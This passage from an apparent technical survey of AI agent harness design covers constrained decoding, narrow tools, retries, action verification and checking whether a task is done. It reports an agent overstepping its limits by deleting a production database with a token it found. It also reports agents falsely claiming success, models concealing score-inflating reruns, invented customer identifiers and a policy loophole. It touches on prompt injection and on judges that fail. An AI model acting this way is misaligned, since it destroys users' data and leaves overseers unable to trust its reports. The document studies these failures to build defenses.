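*P*(*Y*) / (*Z*<sub>1</sub> × *Z*<sub>2</sub> × … × *Z<sub>T</sub>*),

where *Z<sub>t</sub>* is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step *t* on the way to *Y*. No *Z* exceeds one, so the chance can't fall as long as the constraint allows *Y*. Their experiments agree. On a puzzle about joining the last letters of four names, Qwen3-1.7B went from 60.7% to 66.1% when a mask required a fixed form of answer with exactly four letters. Constraints on which answers are possible helped more consistently than constraints on format alone. The proof doesn't cover a constraint on the reasoning itself, and forcing models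 to begin with a set phrase had mixed results.

The strongest evidence for harm comes from very small models. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, had Qwen2.5-1.5B turn 200 requests into calendar entries. Every entry fitted the schema, whether the prompt asked for JSON or a mask enforced the schema, but the share of correct entries fell from 91.5% with the prompt alone to 48.0% with the mask. Nearly all the new errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

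The mask alone can't easily explain this result. If a model already writes valid output every time, a mask for the same schema has almost nothing to remove, and the answers should barely change. Something else must have differed between the two conditions, and it may have been a grammar stricter than the schema. Decoding software often fixes the field order or spacing, which a schema leaves open, and a small model forced into an unfamiliar layout might well copy numbers incorrectly. Ray recommends letting the model solve the task first and applying the constraint afterwards, as happens when a reasoning model thinks before it writes a call. For agents that work this way, the case against constrained decoding is weak, though developers should still measure correct calls separately from valid ones.

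### Allowed values and narrow tools

A plain schema accepts `card_99` even though no such card exists. The harness can prevent this by loading the customer's cards from the database and listing them in the schema as the only allowed values. Because the list differs for each customer, the decoder has to prepare a new grammar for each conversation. For tool-calling formats, this step took more than a second with the original XGrammar and about 10 milliseconds with XGrammar-2.

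Suppose the model has written `"card": "card_` and gives a probability of 50% to "22", 30% to "71" and 20% to numbers that match none of this customer's cards. The mask removes the last group and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.8. The right card, 71, rises from 30% to 37.5%, and the wrong one, 22, rises from 50% to 62.5%. A mask never changes the odds between two allowed options. Some outputs that would have named an invented card now lead to a correct refund, and others lead to a refund to a real but wrong card. The wrong refunds are harder to notice than invented cards because the shop will process them.

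The list must also contain the right answer, which is the condition in Nguyen and colleagues' proof. If the customer wants the refund on a gift card but the list contains only bank cards, the model must choose a wrong value or make no call.

A refund tool with no card argument prevents the model from choosing the wrong card. The tool `return_to_original_card` takes an order and its items, and ordinary code looks up the card. A general tool such as `issue_refund(card, amount)`, by contrast, would let the model send any sum to any card. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025), a chapter of design advice without experiments, recommends giving each tool the narrowest permission that does the job: reading only, simulation only, or changes that are reversible and capped in size. A looser way to stop the model from inventing values is to let it cite an earlier result as the source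 of an argument, as CGAP does.

Narrow tools make an agent less flexible. If a customer wants a gift card, the agent needs another tool, and a shop that covers every case this way ends up with dozens.

### How much format errors still matter

Format errors are now a small part of the problem for strong models. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran 14 models on tasks that used simulated services such as email, calendars and help desks. The tool schemas rejected 3.3% of calls. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rejection rate, 1.1%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 2.1%.

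If 3.3% of calls are rejected, a run of 30 calls would contain about one. This usually does little harm, because the rejected call changes nothing and the model sees the error on its next turn. Choosing the wrong tool explained only 2.5% of the 648 cases in which a model failed the same service or analysis task in all three attempts, while the five most common causes each explained more than 14%.

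According to Albayaydh and colleagues' summary of BFCL, the best models choose functions well within a single turn but do much worse when they have to keep track of state over several turns, decide whether to call a tool at all, or work through a long sequence of calls. A schema can't help much with these problems, since each call may be valid by itself. Special function-calling modes didn't remove errors either. In one category with several functions, models using these modes made the wrong number of calls about 77.5 times on average, compared with 21 for models that wrote calls from a prompt.

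### Error messages and safe retries

When a call does fail, the error message is often the only new information the model gets. If the model passes the word `"jacket"` where the tool requires a list, the message "`items` must be a list; order B contains jacket and scarf" provides nearly everything needed for the next call, while "Invalid request" doesn't identify the mistake.

The model can't fix some errors, so the harness should handle them. Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, found one in their own setup. A configuration mistake gave a tool server the name of a credential instead of its value, so GitHub's API refused every call. The agent kept going, and the run looked like a partial success at a normal cost. Only the agent's closing message mentioned the problem. A harness that stopped at the first rejected credential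 would have saved the cost of the run and exposed the mistake immediately.

An agent should retry after a temporary failure. Ye and colleagues caused up to 60% of service calls to return a server error or a rate-limit error, or to respond two to four seconds late. The share of tasks that models solved at least once in three attempts barely changed, but the share they solved all three times fell by as much as 24 percentage points.

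Suppose the shop records the return of the jacket but its reply gets lost, so the request times out. If the harness tries again, the shop might refund the customer twice. Reading an order again is harmless because the operation is *idempotent*, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. An *idempotency key*, a label that the harness attaches to the request, can make a tool that changes something idempotent too. The shop stores its reply under that label, and if a retry arrives with the same label, it sends back the stored reply without making a second refund.

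The harness should choose the key. If it creates a new key for every call, a model that retries after the timeout gets a new key and may issue a second refund. A key built from the task, the order and the item avoids this, but it would also block the second refund when a customer returns two identical jackets one at a time, unless the shop numbers each jacket separately. For actions with no such protection, Nowaczyk suggests compensating actions, which reverse the original action.

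### The size of the tool list

The harness resends every tool output on each later turn. If a 3,000-token order history comes back at step 3 of a 20-step run, the model processes it 17 more times, or 51,000 tokens. Prompt caching makes the repeats cheaper but doesn't shorten the context. A tool that returns the five latest orders, with a way to request more, keeps most of those tokens out of the context.

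Tool descriptions have the same drawback from the first turn. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a service publish its tools and their schemas to any agent. GitHub's MCP server offers 44 tools. The alternative is to give the agent a command line and rely on what it learned in training about programs such as `git` and `gh`, GitHub's command-line client.

Alier Forment and colleagues compared MCP with a command-line interface, using seven harnesses and five models. In every run, the agent had to find an issue in a repository, create a branch, apply a patch, commit it, open a pull request and count some files. Code then inspected the repository, regardless of what the agent reported. In the 13 combinations of harness and model where the agent completed the task with both interfaces, the MCP runs used between 0.43 and 29 times as many input tokens as the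 command-line runs, with a median of 0.93. Repeats of an identical run typically differed by a factor of 1.5, so most of these ratios are within the noise. The agent failed in 3 of 19 runs with each interface.

The harness made a larger and more consistent difference. The median completed run took 14,660 input tokens in pi, a minimal harness without MCP support, and 288,808 in qwen-code. A 27-billion-parameter model finished the task with 17,416 tokens in one harness and 2.4 million in another. The study doesn't establish which features of the harnesses caused this. One plausible factor is how they deliver the tool list. Four harnesses sent all 44 GitHub tool descriptions with every request and used a median of 216,986 tokens in MCP runs. Hermes sent seven descriptions, fetched the others when the model asked for them, and used 70,836. Only Hermes worked this way, and it differed from the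 other harnesses in other ways too. The study also had only one task, on a service with a mature command-line client.

Fetching tool descriptions on demand would make narrow tools more practical, because a shop could have dozens without sending every description to the model on every turn.

### Code as the action

Designers of coding agents first moved away from the plain shell and then back to it. In 2024, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-agent around commands made for a language model. Its file viewer showed 100 lines at a time, its search capped the number of results, and its editor refused changes that broke the syntax and displayed the error. With GPT-4 Turbo it solved 18% of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, while the same model with only a shell solved 11%. Later designs from the same group and others, such as mini-SWE-agent and Terminus 2, dropped most of these special commands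 and rely on the plain shell. A shell needs only one short description however many programs it can reach, and models' training data includes decades of shell commands.

A shell command or a script can also combine several steps in one action. The shop's whole request fits into five lines:

```
a = get_order("A")
if a["status"] == "pending":
    cancel_order("A")
b = get_order("B")
return_items("B", ["jacket"], b["paid_with"])
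```

The bare loop needed four tool calls and four turns for this. The script keeps the customer's condition on order A, which the ReWOO-style fixed plan had lost, and takes the card from order B. The order records never need to enter the conversation. Alier Forment and colleagues mention an engineering report in which Anthropic substantially cut MCP's token use by having the model write code that calls the tools.

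With a script, the harness can no longer check the call's arguments before the run begins. It can read `card_22` in a single tool call and compare it with the order, but in the script the argument is `b["paid_with"]`, which has no value until line 4 has run. By then, line 3 may have cancelled an order. If the script can reach the shop only through typed functions, each function can still check its arguments when it runs. If the script stops halfway, some of the work is already done, so rerunning it requires the same protection against repeats as retrying a call.

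A general shell doesn't even have that boundary. An agent can make the same change to a repository through `git`, `gh`, a Python one-liner or a direct web request, and a filter that blocks one of these misses the others. Alier Forment and colleagues saw this in a separate experiment, where agents had GitHub's MCP tools but could also reach the repository in other ways. Only 6 of 21 runs used the MCP tools exclusively, and four queried GitHub's web API directly. Telling the agents in the prompt which interface to use made little difference. After the researchers removed the credentials for the other route, every command-line run with recorded tool calls used only the command line.

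## Checking an action before it runs

A narrow tool stops some bad calls, but an agent can still make a well-formed request that it shouldn't make. A check between the request and the tool can stop the call before any money moves, which a check at the end of the run can't do. A *verifier* is any component that accepts or rejects work it didn't produce. It can be a judge, which is a model call (as in CGAP), or a *gate*, which is ordinary code, such as a line that compares two card numbers.

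### Which actions need a check

Checking every action with equal care would be slow, so designers usually sort actions by how easily somebody can undo them:

| Kind of action | Example in the shop | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | look up an order | run it |
| Reversible | change the delivery address of a pending order | store the old value, then run it |
| Irreversible | pay out a refund, send an email | require a rule check, a person's approval, or both |

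The same action can belong in different rows at different times. A new delivery address is easy to correct until the parcel leaves, so the harness has to check the order's state as well as the tool's name.

Human approval works only if the approver sees the relevant facts. An approver may see nothing wrong with "Return the jacket from order B, refund to card_22" unless the harness also shows that the customer paid for order B with card_71. Somebody who gets 30 requests per task is likely to start approving them unread. If an agent makes 30 calls per task and only two are irreversible, the harness can ask about just those two. In customer service, the customer can be the approver. τ-bench's policies require the agent to describe an important change and get an explicit yes from the customer, but its tools run the change whether or not the agent has asked.

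### An agent that deleted a live database

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and it made a single call to the cloud provider Railway.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of the deletion in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. While working on an unrelated problem, the agent found an access token on the user's machine and, without being told to delete anything, used it to delete a storage volume through Railway's API. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway's dashboard delayed such deletions by 48 hours, but the API carried them out immediately with no way to undo them. The call also made the backups look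 unavailable, and PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, at first reported three months of bookings as lost. Railway later recovered the data.

According to the Australian Computer Society (ACS), Crane said that the agent, when asked to explain itself, listed the safety rules it had broken. A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of why it acted, but this one does suggest that the rules were in the agent's instructions and that nothing outside the model enforced them.

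A filter on named tools could easily have missed this call, because the agent sent it as a plain web request. Railway was in a better position to stop it, since every route to the data goes through Railway. It has now added the 48-hour delay to the API, so the same request can be undone whoever sends it. A token limited to one project or environment would also have reduced the possible damage. Railway's own agent holds destructive operations until the user reviews them.

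### Rules about the sequence of calls

Some rules depend on what the agent did earlier in the run. An airline may allow a cancellation only after the agent has confirmed that no flight on the booking has departed, and a gate that checks only the cancel call can't enforce that rule. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that applies such rules twice, first to a written plan and then to each call during the run.

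In a one-time setup, a language model reads the policy and the tool descriptions and drafts two kinds of formal rule, which people then check. A *tool contract* covers a single call, with a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its result. For a payment tool, the amount must be positive and the payment method valid, and the tool must return a confirmation number. A *policy rule* covers the sequence of calls. The rule on cancellations is

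∀*c* : Cancel. ∃*d* : NoneFlown. *d* ≺ *c* ∧ *d*.id = *c*.id ∧ *d*.result = true.

Every cancel call *c* must come after a call *d* that checked the same reservation for departed flights and returned "true", meaning none had departed.

Other rules trace where a value came from, such as a rule that a refund amount must come from a lookup of the reservation. Like CGAP's citations, tracing alone would not stop the wrong jacket refund, because Soteria's check of the plan records which tool supplied a value but not which call. The rule must also state that the card in the return matches the card in the lookup of order B.

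### A plan that code can verify

For each request, a model writes a plan as a *guarded state machine*. Each state is a stage of the work, and each transition between states makes at most one tool call. A *guard* is a condition on data from earlier calls that must be true before the agent can take a transition. The plan ends either in a state where the task is complete or in one where the agent can't safely continue. Standard procedures such as cancelling and refunding become sub-plans with their own contracts, so the model can use them in a larger plan as if they were tools.

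He and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants to cancel a reservation. In their simplified policy, the agent must check for departed flights and may cancel only within 24 hours of booking. The model writes this plan:

| State | Tool call | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | get the reservation | Check age |
| Check age | compute the hours since booking | Apply rules |
| Apply rules | none | Cancel if 24 hours or less, otherwise Refuse |
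| Cancel | cancel the reservation | Done |

The plan follows the 24-hour rule but never checks for departed flights. To find such faults, code translates the plan into logical statements, and Dafny, an automatic program verifier, tries to prove them. Let Σ(*s*) be everything known about the plan's data in state *s*, *g* a guard, and *P* a tool's precondition. Dafny checks three properties:

1. Every call receives valid inputs: Σ(*s*) ∧ *g* ⇒ *P*.
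2. The plan can't get stuck. Every state must be reachable, and at least one guard must hold in each: Σ(*s*) ⇒ *g*<sub>1</sub> ∨ … ∨ *g<sub>n</sub>*. In the example, the booking is either at most 24 hours old or older, so one guard is always true.
3. Every path obeys every policy rule. The verifier keeps a hypothetical log of the calls on each path and tests the rules against it at the end.

The log for the path to "Done" contains a cancel call but no check for departed flights. This breaks the cancellation rule, so Soteria rejects the plan before any tool runs. The model receives a message naming the broken rule and tries again, up to eight times.

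Soteria uses a runtime monitor to check each call because the executor is also a model and can depart from a verified plan. Also, if no plan passes within the retry limit, Soteria goes ahead with the best partly verified one. Before a call runs, the monitor adds it to the log of real calls and blocks it if any rule would fail. For example, if the agent tries to cancel straight after looking up the reservation, the monitor blocks the call and returns a message that the check for departed flights must come first. The executor, which also sees the remaining steps of the plan, makes the check and then cancels successfully. It may leave the plan, for example to look up a second reservation, as long as it breaks no rule.

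Some rules require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it. Blocking a call can't enforce these rules, so Soteria checks that the plan includes the required step and, at the end of the task, that the agent took it.

### What Soteria gains

He and colleagues used 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-Bench, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with files, terminals and documents. They compared Soteria with an unguarded loop, a loop with a model judging each call (NeMo Guardrails), and two loops with rule-based monitors but no plan (AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts). A run succeeded only if it completed the task and broke no rule. The table shows success in percent, first for the best of the four alternatives and then for Soteria:

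| Model | τ²-Bench airline | τ²-Bench retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 50.0 → 60.0 | 20.2 → 35.1 | 2.3 → 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 → 62.0 | 38.6 → 45.6 | 2.3 → 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 → 70.0 | 31.6 → 56.1 | 4.7 → 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 → 88.0 | 46.5 → 90.4 | 11.6 → 18.6 |

The gains range from 4.7 to 43.9 points. Soteria broke no rule in any task, while no alternative followed every rule in more than 93% of tasks on any benchmark. Soteria's perfect compliance follows from its design, since its monitor enforces the same rules used for scoring.

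Soteria's lead shrinks when the score counts only task completion and ignores broken rules. By that measure, it beat all four alternatives in seven of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, tied with the best in three and did worse in two. Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the Toolathlon tasks in the unguarded loop and 18.6% with Soteria.

The unguarded loop also looks weak. With GPT-5.4 mini, it completed 27.2% of the retail tasks. Shrestha and colleagues measured 64.9% for GPT-5 mini in a plain loop on the retail part of the same benchmark, though they scored it differently. The low reasoning effort that He and colleagues used may explain some of the gap. With Opus 4.6, the unguarded agent transferred 23 retail customers to a human, in one case after it had already found everything it needed for the exchange. Much of the retail gain probably comes from a plan that tells the model which change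 to make.

He and colleagues also added Soteria's components one at a time on the 50 airline tasks:

| Version | Success, GPT-5.4 mini | Violations | Success, Gemini 3 Flash | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| With static verification | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| With sub-plans as well | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| With the runtime monitor as well | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

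One task is worth two points, so static verification alone gained at most one task. Sub-plans made the plans shorter and easier to verify, and 65 of 68 passed, compared with 38 of 60 without them. The monitor brought the largest improvement. Counting runs that broke rules, Gemini completed 62% of the tasks with or without it, so the monitor's blocks didn't reduce completion. In a separate test using GPT-5.4 mini, with five runs and only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% success and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

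On the customer-service tasks, Soteria writes a new plan every time the customer replies, and it cost 1.7 to 6.7 times as much as the unguarded loop. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, it cost less than the unguarded loop with all four models.

### The work of writing the rules

People spent a few hours on each benchmark, mostly reading the policy and checking the model's draft rules, and ended up with 24 rules for airline, 33 for retail and 41 for Toolathlon. While auditing the results, He et al. also corrected wrong rules and added missing ones that the first manual check had not caught.

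Models are not yet reliable enough to write a verifier's formal rules alone. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), cites a benchmark in which GPT-4o translated planning problems into PDDL, a formal planning language, with the right meaning 24.8% of the time. The best fine-tuned model did so 34.2% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a wrong rule is hard to notice because the verifier can approve an unsafe plan without reporting any problem.

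Even a correctly translated rule can have a loophole. In one airline run, an unguarded agent upgraded a booking to business class, which the policy allows customers to cancel, and then cancelled it. He et al. consider this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. But their formal eligibility rule requires only an earlier lookup that showed a business cabin, so an agent could satisfy it by looking up the booking again after the upgrade.

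### A model as the checker

Asking a model whether each call is safe requires no formal rules. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested this in 2,970 runs of τ-bench's airline and retail tasks with two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In their most complete design, the same model plans the next move, proposes a call and judges the call against the policy. It gives a reason for each rejection and gets up to three attempts per turn. If it rejects all three, the harness runs the last one anyway, which happened in only 28 runs.

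The judge intercepted up to 94% of the calls that broke the policy. Even so, almost no run was a *safe success*, meaning that the agent completed the task without a violation:

| Model and tasks | Safe success, no judge | Safe success, judge | All successes, no judge | All successes, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 21.5% |
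| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.7% | 25.3% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 2.9% | 4.9% | 5.5% |

Safe success was already near zero without the judge, so the study doesn't show that blocking calls turned safe successes into failures.

A judge can catch 94% of bad calls while nearly all the successes remain unsafe, and the judge's instructions are a likely reason. Sah and colleagues attribute more than 93% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail violations to invented identifiers. In one run without a judge, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up an account for "John Doe" with the ZIP code 12345, and the run still counted as a success on the benchmark. Sah and colleagues had told the judge to approve every tool that searches for a customer's identity, which would include a lookup like this one. They propose, but did not test, a gate that rejects any identifier that didn't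 come from an earlier tool result.

Few runs succeeded after a rejection. The success rate ranged from about 21% down to near zero on some retail tasks. But these agents seldom succeeded even without a rejection. Runs with no rejection or tool error succeeded 21.3% of the time, compared with 18.7% for runs with a rejection but no tool error and 7.7% for runs with both.

The designs with a judge used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the plain loop. This includes the planning calls, so the judge alone must add fewer tokens than the full difference. Dantas and colleagues give the study's main finding their lowest certainty rating, partly because nobody has replicated it.

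### Why the results differ

He and colleagues' Soteria checks calls against formal rules, and after it blocks a call, the executor can see the remaining steps of a plan. In Sah and colleagues' design, a small model judges the calls, and the agent receives a reason for a block but no alternative route. Either difference could matter, but the two studies can't show how much, because they also used different models, tasks and definitions of a violation. Their unguarded loops also performed very differently on airline tasks, with safe success in 28% to 52% of He and colleagues' runs and less than 1% of Sah and colleagues' runs.

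He and colleagues' comparisons are more informative because every agent had the same models, tasks and scoring. Adding the model judge to the unguarded loop raised success in three of the 12 combinations and lowered it in nine. AgentSpec, which checks formal rules but has no plan, also raised it in three and lowered it in nine. Formal rules alone helped no more often than a judge, which suggests that the plan is the important part. But AgentSpec still let some violations through, so it isn't a clean test of formal rules. Nobody ran Soteria's monitor without its plan, or its plan with a model as the judge.

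Dantas and colleagues describe another system in which blocking didn't reduce task completion. Agent-C replaces a forbidden call with a permitted one, and it completed more tasks as a result.

### Fixing the plan before reading untrusted text

A plan written in advance can also protect against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in an email, web page or document that it will read. In *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) and similar designs, a model writes the complete plan from the user's request before any tool runs, and receives no tool output. Hidden instructions then can't add or reorder steps, but they can still supply bad data. If the plan is to pay the account named on an invoice, a forged invoice sends the money to the attacker. *Information-flow control* addresses this by labelling each value according to how trustworthy and how confidential it is.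 A value that combines several sources takes the lowest trust and the highest confidentiality among them. Before the plan runs, code rejects it if an untrusted value would reach a tool that requires trusted input, or if confidential data would reach a tool not cleared for it. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, the label checks reduced the success rate of the tested attack to zero. They also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 53% to 29%, mainly because many legitimate tasks, such as paying a genuine invoice, depend on data from outside.

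## Deciding whether the task is done

An agent can stop too early and tell the customer that everything is done, even if each of its calls passed a check. In a bare loop, only the model that did the work decides whether the task is complete.

### How a run ends

A reply without a tool call ends the bare loop, whether the model has finished, given up or lost track of what remains. An explicit finish action can provide more information. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that control robots by writing code, an agent stops by calling `done` with a report and a claim of either success or failure.

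Both signals come from a model reading the same transcript it worked from. When the shop's agent wrote its closing message, it had received no new information that could correct its confusion of the two cards. Even clear evidence of a mistake often doesn't change what an agent does, as in the failed runs where an agent noticed a problem and carried on.

Models also make the opposite mistake and keep going after they have finished. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) studied embodied agents, which move through an environment and handle objects. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but never reported it in 201 of them, and mostly kept moving around instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to report success in only four episodes. Unless the harness checks the goal itself, it can't distinguish such a run from one that never reached the goal.

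### How much a claim of success is worth

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents claim success after failing. The main sample was 9,876 τ²-Bench runs from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Advani used the final database state to identify the 1,730 failed runs, and text patterns to sort their closing messages into false successes ("your refund has been processed"), honest failures ("I'm unable to apply that") and ambiguous cases. Human and pattern labels agreed on 91.5% of 200 checked messages.

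| Domain | Runs | Failed runs | Failures claimed as successes | Success rate, all runs | Success rate, runs that claimed success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 78% | 89% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 78% | 88% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 89% | over 99% |

The last column can be calculated from the others if every successful run ended with a claim of success. In the airline domain, the agent's claim that it has finished raises the chance that the task is done from 78% to 89%, so about one such claim in nine is false.

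In the telecom domain, the simulated customer can see the phone's state and can object if the agent wrongly announces that the connection works. Advani suggests that this independent view reduces false successes, but treats the idea as a hypothesis because only one domain gave the customer such a view, and it had only 15 false successes.

The models reported from 13% (GPT-5.2) to 79% (Qwen3-Max-Thinking) of their failures as successes. Qwen3-Max-Thinking is a reasoning model, but in these runs it tended to reason that the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

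Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps such as email, payments and music. AppWorld agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they stop, so the labels don't depend on wording. Of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded verdict, agents had recorded "success" in 75.8%. The models were old (GPT-4o was one of the newest), and the figure excludes two of the four agent designs because they recorded success whatever happened. False claims were more common on the easiest tasks (88.2%) than on the hardest (70.1%).

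In *CodeActionBench*, an independent verifier agreed with 88% to 98% of the agents' success claims, depending on the model and harness. This is consistent with Advani's results, in which about 93% of the success claims on τ²-Bench were true. These are shares of all success claims, and they are high because most runs succeed. When a run fails, the agent often still claims success.

Newer models still overclaim. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review collections of files that fitted in their context windows. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Even so, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in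 another 27.5% it didn't mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

Coding agents make similar claims in everyday use. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 work reports from real conversations with developers. In one conversation, an agent reported that it had fixed missing database tables, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent's new routine had discarded every database command because each began with a comment. Once a user challenged a claim like this, resolving it took 4.3 more user messages on average.

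### What misled the judges

Another model can read the run and judge whether it succeeded, but in Advani's tests the best such judge did only somewhat better than guessing. The tests covered five judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) and five kinds of prompt, one of which was a checklist. Judges were scored by *AUROC*, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The best judge, Sonnet 4.5 with the closing message removed, scored 0.64. When it was also given the full task specification, which the agent never had, it scored 0.63.

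The three judges that Advani examined put too much weight on confident wording. They rated runs with phrases like "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs that admitted failure, regardless of the actual outcome. Among failed runs, they therefore gave lower ratings to the agents that were honest about failing.

Simple text classifiers did much better. They learn from labelled runs which words and word pairs in the closing message go with failure. On tasks absent from their training data, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83. Advani also reports that having people review the 10% of runs ranked most suspicious would catch 72% of the false successes with the classifier and 13% with the best judge. This comparison overstates the classifier's advantage. The published precision figures imply that nearly half the runs in the judge's sample were false successes,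 so reviewing 10% of that sample could catch only about a fifth of them. AUROC is the fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the proportion of false successes in the sample.

When Advani trained the classifiers on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, AUROC dropped below 0.7, because much of what they learn is the vocabulary of one domain. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, AUROC rose to around 0.8. Rewriting the closing messages of honest failures in a confident style changed the verdicts of both classifiers and judges in 20% to 25% of cases.

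No judge exceeded 0.54 on AppWorld, and Advani counts this as a second failure of the judges. The result is weak evidence because every run in that test had failed, so a judge that correctly marked them all as failures would have scored about 0.5.

The judges in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and a current model with the right evidence can do far better. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the agent's report, the trajectory that led to it and a list of the kinds of false claim that agents make. It reached a macro-F1 of 93% on 419 reports. This score is averaged over faithful and unfaithful reports and falls with both misses and false alarms. The same model scored about 13 points lower with only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims. The test measured whether the agent's own records supported the report, which is easier than checking whether the software works.

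A judge's accuracy also depends on how much of the evidence it can see. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, collected correct verdicts from seven judge models and then hid part of the evidence, as real harnesses often do. About 31% of the correct verdicts became wrong or disappeared when a summary replaced several low-level operations, and the same share did when the judge saw only the result of a subagent's work. Replacing the early history with a marker did the same to 20%. Restoring the evidence recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. When evidence was missing, judges that had to cite it tended to decline to judge, while judges that answered directly more often gave a wrong verdict.

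### Can a model correct itself?

Researchers have argued since 2023 about whether a model can improve an answer by reviewing it. Huang and colleagues reported that year that models became less accurate when they revised their reasoning without outside feedback. They also pointed out that some earlier gains came from experiments that used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising, which no agent can do in practice. CRITIC, a method from the same year, has the model check its output with external tools and revise it using the results. These findings are compatible because CRITIC gives the model new information, while Huang and colleagues tested a model that reread its own work.

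Later experiments mostly support this distinction. GPT-4o's plans got worse when it reviewed them with no outside signal, whereas the agents in ReInBench, which received a new observation at every step, repaired about half of their errors. Self-checks did help the plain loop a little in the tests of CGAP, but its runs also contained tool results that the model could reread.

Another problem is that a model may have the information and still not act on it, as recent tests by Epoch AI, a research group, show. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe giving Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new training technique. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which lets random variation make a useless method look better. The transcripts show that both knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only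 in passing, Sol's left them out, and the researchers had to check every result. Asking the models to review their reports again would probably have achieved little, because they already knew what was wrong.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an honest mistake by GPT-6 Astra. The agent ran a pilot experiment with a token budget so small that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. A gate that counted empty answers would have flagged the setup before the agent drew any conclusion from it.

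*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November follow-up in which none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. In a bare loop, a model that overrates its first attempt will stop after it.

Agents can correct themselves when they can test their claims. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), a newsletter summary of a large experiment with AI research agents, reports that 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Most of their experiments used small models, so the agents could check results by running code.

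### What makes a check worth having

Afoud and Wu require that a separate component judge the agent's work and that the harness enforce the verdict. Each check must inspect one level of the work, such as a single step or the final answer, so that a rejection also shows where the fault arose. The number of rejections must be limited, and when the agent reaches the limit, it must decline and name the level that failed. The evidence on judges adds another condition, that the check should read something the worker did not write.

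For a database, a gate can meet all of these. These queries check the shop's two requests after the agent has finished:

```
-- Order A is cancelled, or it had already left
SELECT status IN ('cancelled', 'shipped', 'delivered')
FROM orders WHERE id = 'A';

-- The jacket's refund goes to the card that paid for order B
SELECT r.refund_card = o.paid_with
FROM returns r JOIN orders o ON o.id = r.order_id
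WHERE o.id = 'B' AND r.item = 'jacket';

-- The customer keeps the scarf
SELECT COUNT(*) = 0
FROM returns WHERE order_id = 'B' AND item <> 'jacket';
```

Each query must return exactly one row, containing "true". For the run with the wrong refund, the second query returns "false" because the return record contains `card_22` and the order contains `card_71`. If the agent had never requested the return, the query would return no row and the gate would also fail. The wording of the agent's closing message doesn't affect either result.

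The harness then needs a different ending. In the pseudocode for the bare loop, these lines replace the two that return the model's text:

```
if reply.tool_call is None:
    problems = [g.message for g in gates if not g.passes(database)]
    if not problems:
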